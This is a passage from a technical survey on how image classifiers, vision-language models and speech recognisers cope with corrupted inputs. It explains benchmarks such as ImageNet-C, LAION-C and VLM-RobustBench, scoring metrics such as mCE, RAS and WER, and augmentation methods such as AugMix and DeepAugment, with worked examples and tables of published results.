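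The 2019 rule explicitly allows training with other distortions, including uniform noise. Uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, so a developer can follow the rule and still train a model on distortions similar to those in a fifth of the test.

Other versions, including one based on CIFAR-10, use smaller images. They need less compute, but according to the 2018 paper, results on images of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger ones.

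### Corruption error and mCE

Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares the model with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Both sums are taken over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's sum adjusts for difficulty, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. If a model's error rates in fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 70, 80, 88, 94 and 98%, the sums are 250 and 430, and the corruption error is 250/430, or 58%.

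The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any picture, clean or corrupted. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error from every term:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. If the model in the example has a clean error of 24%, the sums become 130 and 212.5, and the relative corruption error is 61%. If its clean error were 5% and its errors in fog were unchanged, the ordinary score would still be 58%, but the relative score would rise to 106%. The model with 5% clean error is still the better choice, because it is more accurate on clean pictures and no worse in fog. The relative score measures how much accuracy a model loses under corruption,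 and is a poor guide to which model to use.

Hendrycks and Dietterich needed both scores to interpret the progress of the preceding years:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. AlexNet's error rate rises 35 percentage points, from 43.5% on clean pictures to about 79% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's rises 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on corrupted pictures only because it starts from a lower error rate. By contrast, the larger networks in the same paper, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101, lose noticeably less accuracy under corruption than AlexNet.

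A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a model's answer changes across a sequence of more than 30 nearly identical frames made from one photograph, for example by slowly enlarging it. When the scale changed gradually, ResNet-18 gave different answers for 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. A network can improve on one test and not the other. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, lowered the mCE of VGG-19 from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its five most likely answers slightly less stable.

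### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The lowest mCE in the 2019 paper was 62.2, for ResNeXt-101. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested several ResNet-50 networks that had been trained to be more robust. The best of them used DeepAugment, a method that trains on artificially distorted pictures, and its results average about 61. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report 53.6 for the newer ConvNeXt-base network and 50.7 after applying their own training method, S&D.

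| Year of paper | Model | mCE | Practice with similar distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNeXt-101 | 62.2 | none added |
| 2021 | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | about 61 | trained on distorted pictures |
| 2026 | ConvNeXt-base | 53.6 | trained with strong image alterations |
| 2026 | ConvNeXt-base with S&D | 50.7 | as above, plus a selection step that uses corrupted copies |

An mCE of 50.7 corresponds to errors on roughly 40% of the corrupted pictures. The network's error rate on clean pictures is 17.1%, so corruption adds about 23 percentage points, compared with 35 for AlexNet. This improvement includes a real gain in robustness, unlike the change from AlexNet to ResNet-50. S&D lowers clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%.

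These are the best results within each paper, not the best ever reported. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, compared 40 models that classify at least 60% of ImageNet-C images correctly, which roughly matches or beats the last row of the table. Some of these models were trained on web-scale collections, so it is much harder to tell which distortions were in their training data. One such collection, LAION, was gathered from the web with little filtering. When Li and colleagues searched it for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures.

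Whether training on a benchmark's distortions invalidates the scores depends on what the scores are for. A manufacturer that wants a camera to work in fog has no reason to object to a model trained on fog, and may well prefer one. But a researcher can't use distortions the model was trained on to test whether it can handle ones nobody foresaw.

### Newer corruptions and other tasks

One way to reduce the effect of practice is to test on different corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar, which Eric Mintun and colleagues introduced in 2021, has ten that ImageNet-C lacks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, gains on ImageNet-C did not always carry over to ImageNet-C-bar. Adding S&D to AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of each picture, lowered mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. With ConvNeXt-base, however, S&D reduced mCE by about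 3 points on both sets.

3D Common Corruptions (2022) has 12 corruptions, several of which depend on the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Synthetic fog can thicken with distance, for example, and lens blur can affect the foreground while the background stays sharp. For an ordinary photograph, software has to estimate the distances, and any errors affect the corrupted image. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 73.2 on this set, compared with 76.7 on ImageNet-C. These figures don't show which set is harder, because each is relative to AlexNet's errors on that set.

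Other researchers have applied corruptions to object detection and segmentation, which require more detailed answers. In object detection, a model draws a box around each object and names it. The usual score, mAP, is higher when the model finds more of the objects, places the boxes accurately and raises few false alarms. In segmentation, the model assigns a category to every pixel. Its score, mIoU, is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories. If the two regions for "dog" share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, the score for that category is 60%.

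| Test set | Task | Model | Clean score | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | detection | Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 17.5 |
| COCO-C | detection | YOLOv8s | 46.1 | 25.5 |
| Cityscapes-C | segmentation | Mask2Former | 79.3 | 40.8 |
| ADE20K-C | segmentation | Mask2Former | 47.2 | 25.2 |
| VOC-C | segmentation | DeepLabV3+ | 75.9 | 44.9 |

In these results from Yang and colleagues, models keep between 47% and 59% of their clean score. The requirement that a distortion preserve the correct label is also harder to meet for these tasks. An elastically stretched image of a dog still shows a dog, but the dog's outline has moved, so the correct pixel labels must move with it.

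### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. It has 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, with six distortions at five levels:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
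- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes scatters between 150 and 1,000 circles, squares and stars over it.
- Stickers pastes on between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

To check that these distortions are less familiar, the LAION-C paper compared LAION-C and ImageNet-C with the LAION collection using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the features a neural network extracts. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also score lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, but this is weaker evidence because a picture can be difficult without being unfamiliar. For example, if stickers cover nine-tenths of a dog, most models will fail however many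 such pictures they have seen.

LAION-C has 16 categories, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 19.9%, while EVA-G, a much larger model with far more training data, reached 67.5%. EVA-G also received larger images, so training data alone may not explain the gap. Still, web-trained models did not lose most of their advantage on LAION-C. They should have if they did well on ImageNet-C only because they had seen similar images.

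ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models similarly but not identically. Across the 40 models that did well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks order about one pair of models in six differently. LAION-C can therefore add information about how a model responds to unfamiliar distortions. It does not replace tests with fog or sensor noise, because cameras do not produce distortions like its mosaics of other photographs. It will stay useful only as long as developers do not train on it.

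### Corruptions that overlap

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C have equal weight in mCE, but several of them test nearly the same ability. Laugros and colleagues measured this by training one network on pictures with corruption a, an identical network on pictures with corruption b, and a third on clean pictures only. For each network, robustness to a corruption is its accuracy under that corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is the share of the training benefit that carries over, averaged in both directions:

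overlap(a, b) = ½ · [gain on b from training on a / gain on b from training on b + gain on a from training on b / gain on a from training on a]

Gains are measured against the network trained on clean pictures, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose training on shot noise raises robustness to shot noise from 0.40 to 0.90, and training on Gaussian noise raises it to 0.85. Training on Gaussian noise then gives 0.45/0.50, or 90%, of the gain from training on shot noise. If 80% carries over in the other direction, the overlap is the average of the two, 0.85.

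They computed this for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 of ImageNet's categories and two network designs, which gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. Corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped substantially. A training method that lowers the corruption error by 40 points on each of the three noises, and has no effect on the other corruptions, would therefore lower mCE by 8 points, although it has arguably solved only one problem.

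To see whether this affects published results, Laugros and colleagues divided the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C into eight that overlap strongly (noise, blur and pixelation) and the other seven. They also added two corruptions of their own that overlap with none of the 15. One covers the border of the picture with a uniform colour, and the other covers a square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Covered border | Covered square |
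|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

The figures are corruption errors. All three robust networks improved most on the overlapping group. ANT and DeepAugment did best on that group but were worse than the standard network when part of the picture was covered. A covered square is a crude model of mud on a lens, so a manufacturer that chose the network with the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) could end up with one that handles dirt worse than a standard ResNet-50.

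Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it does not overlap with the existing ones. This would make the test more varied, but not necessarily more realistic. If a camera works mostly at night, noise affects nearly every picture and should have a large weight, even if the types of noise overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a measure of average-case robustness that weights corruptions by their frequency, but their mean corruption error (mCE) does not. A single set of weights would not suit every product, but a manufacturer can calculate its own average by weighting the 75 separate error rates to match the conditions in its operating domain.

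### Severities that hide the object

At the highest severities, some images may be too distorted to show the labelled object. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing" but did not test how many images people can still recognise. The Bayes error on ImageNet-C is therefore unknown, and so is the share of ConvNeXt-base's errors that a better model could avoid.

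To find out how much information LAION-C's six distortions leave in a picture, Li and colleagues trained a large model on pictures with the same distortions. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, its accuracy rose from 19% to 90%, so nearly all of those pictures still contain enough information to identify the category. At the strongest level of Mosaic, it rose only from 15% to 48%. The remaining errors may be due to lost information or to imperfect training.

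A correct answer does not prove that the object is still visible. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, and Geometric Shapes hide between 62% and 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that models answer correctly at the higher levels by using what remains of the background. Guessing "boat" from a strip of water may be acceptable in a photo library, but a similar guess would be dangerous in a car that must detect whether a child is behind the mud.

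### A failure hidden in the average

A model can fail completely on one of the 15 corruptions and still have a good average. AlexNet's average error in fog is 81.9%, so a model that gets every foggy picture wrong has a corruption error of 100/81.9, or 122%. If its corruption error is 50% on each of the other 14, its average is 54.8%, which is lower, and therefore better, than that of a competitor with 57% on all 15.

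| | Corruption error in fog | Corruption error on the other 14 | mCE | Foggy pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always fails in fog | 122 | 50 | 54.8 | 0% |
| Competitor | 57 | 57 | 57.0 | 53% |

The model that never works in fog has the better mCE.

Real networks are less extreme, but their results still vary widely between corruptions. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 32% of pictures under brightness changes and 77% under impulse noise, a difference hidden by its mCE of 76.7. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal influence on the mCE. Reducing a network's average error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness, where AlexNet does comparatively well, but by only 1.1 points for impulse noise. A developer can therefore improve the mCE more by preventing errors in bright pictures than by preventing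 the same number in noisy ones.

Reporting the error rate for the worst corruption and severity alongside the average would reveal most failures that the average hides. This would require no extra tests, since calculating mean corruption error (mCE) already requires all 75 error rates.

### People and models on the same pictures

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman" because of how they handled corruption. Two years later that was no longer true of the best models, at least when people saw each picture only briefly. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people in a darkened laboratory and recorded 85,120 answers. Of the 17 sets of pictures, twelve had distortions of varying strength, such as noise, blur or low contrast, and five had changes of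 style, such as sketches and silhouettes. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further visual processing, before the participant chose one of 16 categories.

Researchers tested 52 models and human participants on the same 17 sets of pictures. The best models were more accurate than the participants on most of the sets, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures also had a higher average accuracy. The amount of training data had the largest effect, and the most robust ordinary networks had learned from 14 million to 940 million pictures. The more strongly developers had trained a network to withstand adversarial attacks, the worse it handled random distortions.

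The short viewing time favours the models. Geirhos and colleagues chose it to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, but a driver or a radiologist can look for longer. The result shows that models can outperform people who see an image only briefly.

Li and colleagues gave people more time in their 2025 experiment with LAION-C. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose a category, and could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. They gave 11,400 answers in total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all five levels.

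| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

On the first three distortions, the best people and the best models are about equal. Each participant saw only 300 pictures per distortion, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than any of these three differences. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, people did better than every model. The models clearly lead on pictures with uneven brightness and on pictures in which most of the object is covered, though part of their lead on the covered pictures may come from using the background. The claim by Li and colleagues that the best models now match or outperform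 the best people therefore holds for these scores, but the scores are weaker evidence that models are better at recognising a partly hidden object.

Similar accuracy does not mean that people and models fail on the same pictures. Both studies measured this with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, p_e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If p_o is 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean they are wrong on exactly the same pictures, and 0 would mean they agree no more than expected by chance.

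On LAION-C, agreement between people and models (κ) stayed below about 0.45. Only one person saw each picture, so the experiment does not show how often two people would agree. Geirhos and colleagues showed the same pictures to several people and found that models make different errors from humans, while even quite different models tend to make the same errors as each other. A driver who sees the road clearly through light fog therefore can't assume that the car's camera system does too, and a second neural network may fail on the same pictures as the first.

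## Vision-language and speech models on distorted inputs

A vision-language model receives an image and a question and writes an answer. It typically combines an image encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, with a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text what answers usually follow a given question. When asked about the colour of the grass in a photograph, the combined model can output "green" without using the image, so a correct answer does not prove that the image influenced it.

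### How much an answer depends on the image

A simple check is to ask the same questions without the image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, define the visual gain as

VG = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

Nine vision-language models answered samples of multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, with and without the images. MMBench (869 questions) mostly tests perception, while MMMU-Pro (532 questions) tests professional knowledge in 30 subjects, with ten options per question. On average, the image raised accuracy by 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, answered 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the image and 24.4% without it, compared with 10% expected from random guessing.

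A model that ignores the image loses no accuracy when the image is distorted. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the accuracy lost to a corruption by the visual gain, which is how much the clean image improves accuracy over no image. They call the result the relative corruption error, though it differs from the ImageNet-C score of that name. At 100%, the model does no better with the distorted image than with no image. Strong elastic stretching lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 7.4 points, which is 104% of its visual gain. On MMBench, where its visual gain is 48.2 points, the same loss would be only 15%.

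### Which distortions do the most damage

VLM-RobustBench includes 49 types of image distortion. It applies 42 of them in software at low, medium and high severity, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Nine answered directly, and two wrote out their reasoning first.

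On MMBench, accuracy fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of a direct-answer model and a low-severity corruption. At high severity, accuracy fell by at most one point in only 94 combinations, and by more than ten points in 38. Upsampling, which enlarges an image by estimating new pixels between the existing ones, was the most harmful corruption. At high severity, it lowered average accuracy from 88% to 57%.

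| Points lost on MMBench (low / medium / high severity) | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that models tolerate changes in brightness or compression but are fragile when resampling or stretching alters the spatial structure. They also argue that severity is a poor guide to difficulty, since mild frosted-glass blur does more harm than strong JPEG compression. This comparison is weak evidence, because the severity levels of different corruptions have no common unit. The results for frosted-glass blur alone are more surprising, since the drop in performance shrinks as severity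 rises. Perhaps the mild setting damages some detail that these models depend on, or the software's settings don't rank this blur by how much information it removes.

The proposed explanation for the fragility to spatial distortions is that most of these encoders cut the image into square patches. Stretching moves parts of an object from one patch to another, while darkening leaves them in place. The explanation is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it.

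Some of the losses come from outdated answer labels. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, flipping it left to right lowered them by 6.9, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. A left-right flip changes the correct answer to a question about what is to the left of the dog, and inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a bus. The benchmark keeps the original answers, so it violates the label-preservation condition for such questions and counts some correct answers as errors.

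The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost more accuracy on distorted images than the direct-answer version, but it remained more accurate. On clean MMMU-Pro questions, it scored 50.0%, compared with 35.2% for the direct-answer version. Across the 133 distortion settings, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points, to about 46%, while the direct-answer version's fell by about 0.5 points, to about 35%. The reasoning version probably lost more because it had been extracting more information from the images.

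### What corruption does to the image encoder

Many vision-language models use the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can also classify pictures by itself. It turns a picture into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and turns each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog", into a list t of the same length. The predicted label is the one with the largest dot product z·t.

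Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, found that embeddings of different pictures become more alike as corruption gets stronger. They measured how far apart the classes' average embeddings were, using small photographs from 100 categories, both clean and under 15 corruptions at five severities each. Across these 76 settings, this separation had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

They explain this with a simplified model of two equally common classes. Let m be the strength of the features that identify the class, b the strength of irrelevant features such as the background, c the strength of the features that the corruption adds, and s its severity. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the separation between classes is

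m / (m + b + s²·c)

If m, b and c are all 1, the separation falls from 1/2 on clean pictures to 1/3 at s = 1 and 1/6 at s = 2. The embedding still encodes the dog, but the fog takes up a growing share of its fixed length. The high correlation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a corruption that destroys the evidence for "dog" would also lower both the separation and the accuracy.

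*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 models trained in other ways. It tested them on ten natural variations in photographs, such as pose, background and object size, rather than on sensor distortions. After allowing for overall accuracy, CLIP models did better on six of the ten, including unusual colours and textures, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. In separate tests with 3D Common Corruptions, CLIP models with convolutional encoders, which slide small filters across the picture, were more stable than those that cut the picture into patches. This is consistent with the patch explanation.

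Tu and colleagues also tested pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One CLIP model followed the shape in 57.5% of its correct answers, but in only 40.1% after further training on ImageNet. Noise and blur mainly damage texture, so adapting CLIP to a product in this way may make it somewhat less robust, although these figures do not measure the loss.

### Higher accuracy with less reliable confidence

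A vision-language model gives each answer option a probability, and a distortion can change these probabilities without changing the answer. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called Bench-C to measure such changes. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and used three small models to find those whose answers varied under corruption. The final set has 849 questions, each with 19 corruptions at five severities, for a total of 80,655 distorted versions. Because of this selection, models fail on Bench-C more often than they would on ordinary questions.

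The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) compares a model's probabilities before and after the corruption. It uses two quantities:

- C is the gap between confidence and correctness. If the most probable option has probability p, C is 1 − p when that option is right and p when it is wrong.
- S is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that it is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely.

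With ΔC and ΔS for the changes that the corruption causes, and [x]₊ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the score is

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊·[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊·[−ΔC]₊

The first term rewards a smaller gap. The second adds a penalty if the gap grows while the model becomes more decisive, for example by becoming more confident in a wrong answer. The third takes away part of the reward if the gap shrinks but the model becomes less decisive.

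Suppose a model answers five questions, each with two options, before and after a mild blur.

| Questions | Clean image | Blurred image | ΔC | ΔS | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right, p = 0.9 | right, p = 0.6 | +0.30 | +0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1 | wrong, p = 0.6 | right, p = 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| 1 | wrong, p = 0.6 | wrong, p = 0.9 | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

With the blur, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the average RAS is −0.24. The model had only slightly favored a wrong option on the fourth question, so a small change was enough to switch it to the right one. The three answers that were already right stayed right, but their wide margins shrank considerably, which accuracy doesn't measure.

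Across the 13 models Sui and colleagues tested, 4.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and 12.0% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by about 7 points. However, they report that mild corruption can raise accuracy. Saxena and colleagues found gains of less than half a point on their own questions, or about four questions on MMBench, and warn that these gains may be noise.

The hidden loss of confidence was also smaller in practice than in the example. When an answer stayed right, confidence fell by only about 2 percentage points on average. Most of the negative RAS came from answers that became wrong, which accuracy already counts. Each model's rank by RAS is within two places of its rank by accuracy loss. RAS is more useful for finding individual failures. In 23% of the comparisons, the gap grew while the model became more decisive, and a degradation detector based on low confidence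 would probably miss these cases.

As on ImageNet-C, the size of the accuracy loss is a poor basis for choosing a model. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most accuracy (11.5 points) and had the worst RAS, but it still answered 55% of the distorted questions correctly, more than any other model. Falcon2-VLM lost only 4 points but answered 40% correctly.

Researchers can read the option probabilities of all 13 models directly. For closed models, Sui and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and counted the answers. On 100 questions, GPT-4o's score fell by 7.6 points and Qwen3-VL-Plus's by 8.4, both from about 68%. No published test of this kind appears to cover the strongest closed models of 2026.

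### Compressed models for small devices

Models on phones and in cars often have to fit into little memory. Developers can train a smaller model or store each weight of a large one with fewer bits. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared SmolVLM2-500M, a small model with about 500 million parameters, with a version of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B that uses 4 bits per weight.

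The test applied only a moderate blur, to 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly when sharp. Each model got 97 of the blurred pictures right. The 95% confidence interval for each model's drop in accuracy runs from 0 to 7 percentage points, so the test is too small to show whether the two models differ.

Erol also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 16 bits per weight. It got 97 right both before and after blurring, while the compressed version fell from 100 to the same score. Erol takes this as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur. But he had chosen the pictures because the compressed version got them right, so its score had to start at 100 and could not rise.

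The results for confidence are more worrying, even though they come from clean pictures. On 2,000 questions, the compressed Qwen model had an average confidence of 0.999 but was right only 55.6% of the time. Every answer had a confidence above 0.9, so rejecting uncertain answers would not help. Erol calculates confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, which partly measure how predictable the wording is. SmolVLM2's confidence varied more, but its accuracy was about 45% whether its confidence was 0.45 or 0.75.

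Erol also asked both models whether it was true that a picture did not show something that was visible in it. On 100 captioned photographs, SmolVLM2 wrongly answered "yes" every time, and Qwen did so 14 times. A model that always answers "yes" would also pass any test that only checks whether its answers stay the same when fog is added.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers also combine what reaches the sensor with what the model has learned about language. The usual measure of their errors is the word error rate:

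WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the model replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number of words spoken. Suppose a doctor dictates "do not take the blue tablets with milk" and the transcript reads "do take the blue tablet with milk". One word is missing and one has changed, so the WER is 2/8, or 25%. Both errors count equally, although the missing "not" reverses the instruction and "tablet" does no harm. The rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many words.

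The severity of background noise has a physical unit, unlike the severity of most image corruptions. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average power of the speech with that of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Software creates a test recording by multiplying a noise recording by a factor g and adding it to clean speech. If the two recordings start with equal power, g = 0.316 gives 10 dB, because the noise power is multiplied by g², which is about 0.1.

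The same signal-to-noise ratio can describe very different conditions. Suppose a steady hum and a series of door slams both give a ratio of 10 dB averaged over a recording. If the slams fill only a tenth of the recording, the ratio during a slam is 0 dB. The hum may leave every word intelligible, while the slams drown out a few. Background chatter occupies the same frequencies as the speaker's voice and contains real words that the model may add to the transcript. A hospital therefore needs a separate WER for each kind of noise on its wards.

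The language patterns a speech recogniser has learned can also hide damage to the audio. If a door slam covers the word "milk" after "a glass of", the recogniser may well restore it from the context, and the word error rate stays at zero. If the slam covers the end of "fifteen" in "fifteen milligrams", "fifty" fits the context equally well, so the transcript may be fluent but give the wrong dose.

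## Experiments on making models more robust

Training a model on noisy pictures is the obvious way to make it more robust to noise. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how far this helps in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time, and collected about 83,000 answers from people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Three standard networks trained on undistorted pictures did worse than people on most of the twelve distortions tested. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle".

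The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted pictures. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. On other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on ordinary pictures and sometimes worse.

The most striking failures involved two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Networks trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions barely helped. Networks trained on eight distortions, including one of the two noises, did well on all eight but classified only 11 to 14% of images correctly under the other noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

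These tests were harsh because the software removed the colour and reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. That may be why the result is less encouraging than that of Laugros and colleagues, who found that training on one kind of ImageNet-C noise largely carries over to the others. Researchers still use the 2018 networks and human answers, for example in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026).

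### Training on noise and mixed alterations

Training on distorted pictures, known as data augmentation, adjusts the model f to minimise

E[ loss(f(T(x)), y) ], with T drawn from Q

where the loss measures how wrong an answer is and Q is the distribution of distortions that the developer chose for training. The product needs to work under P, the distribution it meets in use, and the formula puts no value on distortions that Q never produces. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, gives rotation as an example: practice on turns of up to 10 degrees may not prepare a model for larger ones.

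The simplest form of noise training adds fresh noise to a picture each time the network trains on it. Patch Gaussian adds the noise only inside a square, so the network also trains on clean detail. ANT trains a second network to produce noise that makes the classifier more likely to err.

AugMix uses ordinary image edits instead:

1. Make several copies of a photograph and apply a few random edits to each, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels.
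2. Average the copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original photograph, again in a random proportion.
4. Repeat this to get a second mixture, and penalise the network if it gives different probabilities for the original and the two mixtures.

If a pixel has brightness 100 in the original and 180, 60 and 96 in three copies, averaging the copies with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 gives about 131. Blending that result equally with the original gives about 115. DeepAugment produces stranger pictures by passing each photograph through an image-processing network while randomly disturbing the network's internal calculations.

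In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) compared these methods on ImageNet-C and on their own set, ImageNet-C-bar. To build it, they wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, and chose severities that made the two sets equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. AutoAugment, in the table, is a set of image edits chosen to improve accuracy on clean pictures.

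| ResNet-50 trained with | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

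Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Even the best combination cuts the error by only about 2 percentage points on a corruption called inverse sparkles, compared with 31 points on a regular wave pattern laid over the picture. The ANT and DeepAugment models came from their developers, who used different training settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

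### Why resemblance matters

A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues suggests why the gains shrink. They trained networks on various edits of CIFAR-10 pictures, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Shifts and other geometric edits helped, while colour edits did not. When software averages three copies of a picture, each shifted by one more pixel, the result is

x′(i, j) = ⅓·x(i, j) + ⅓·x(i − 1, j) + ⅓·x(i − 2, j)

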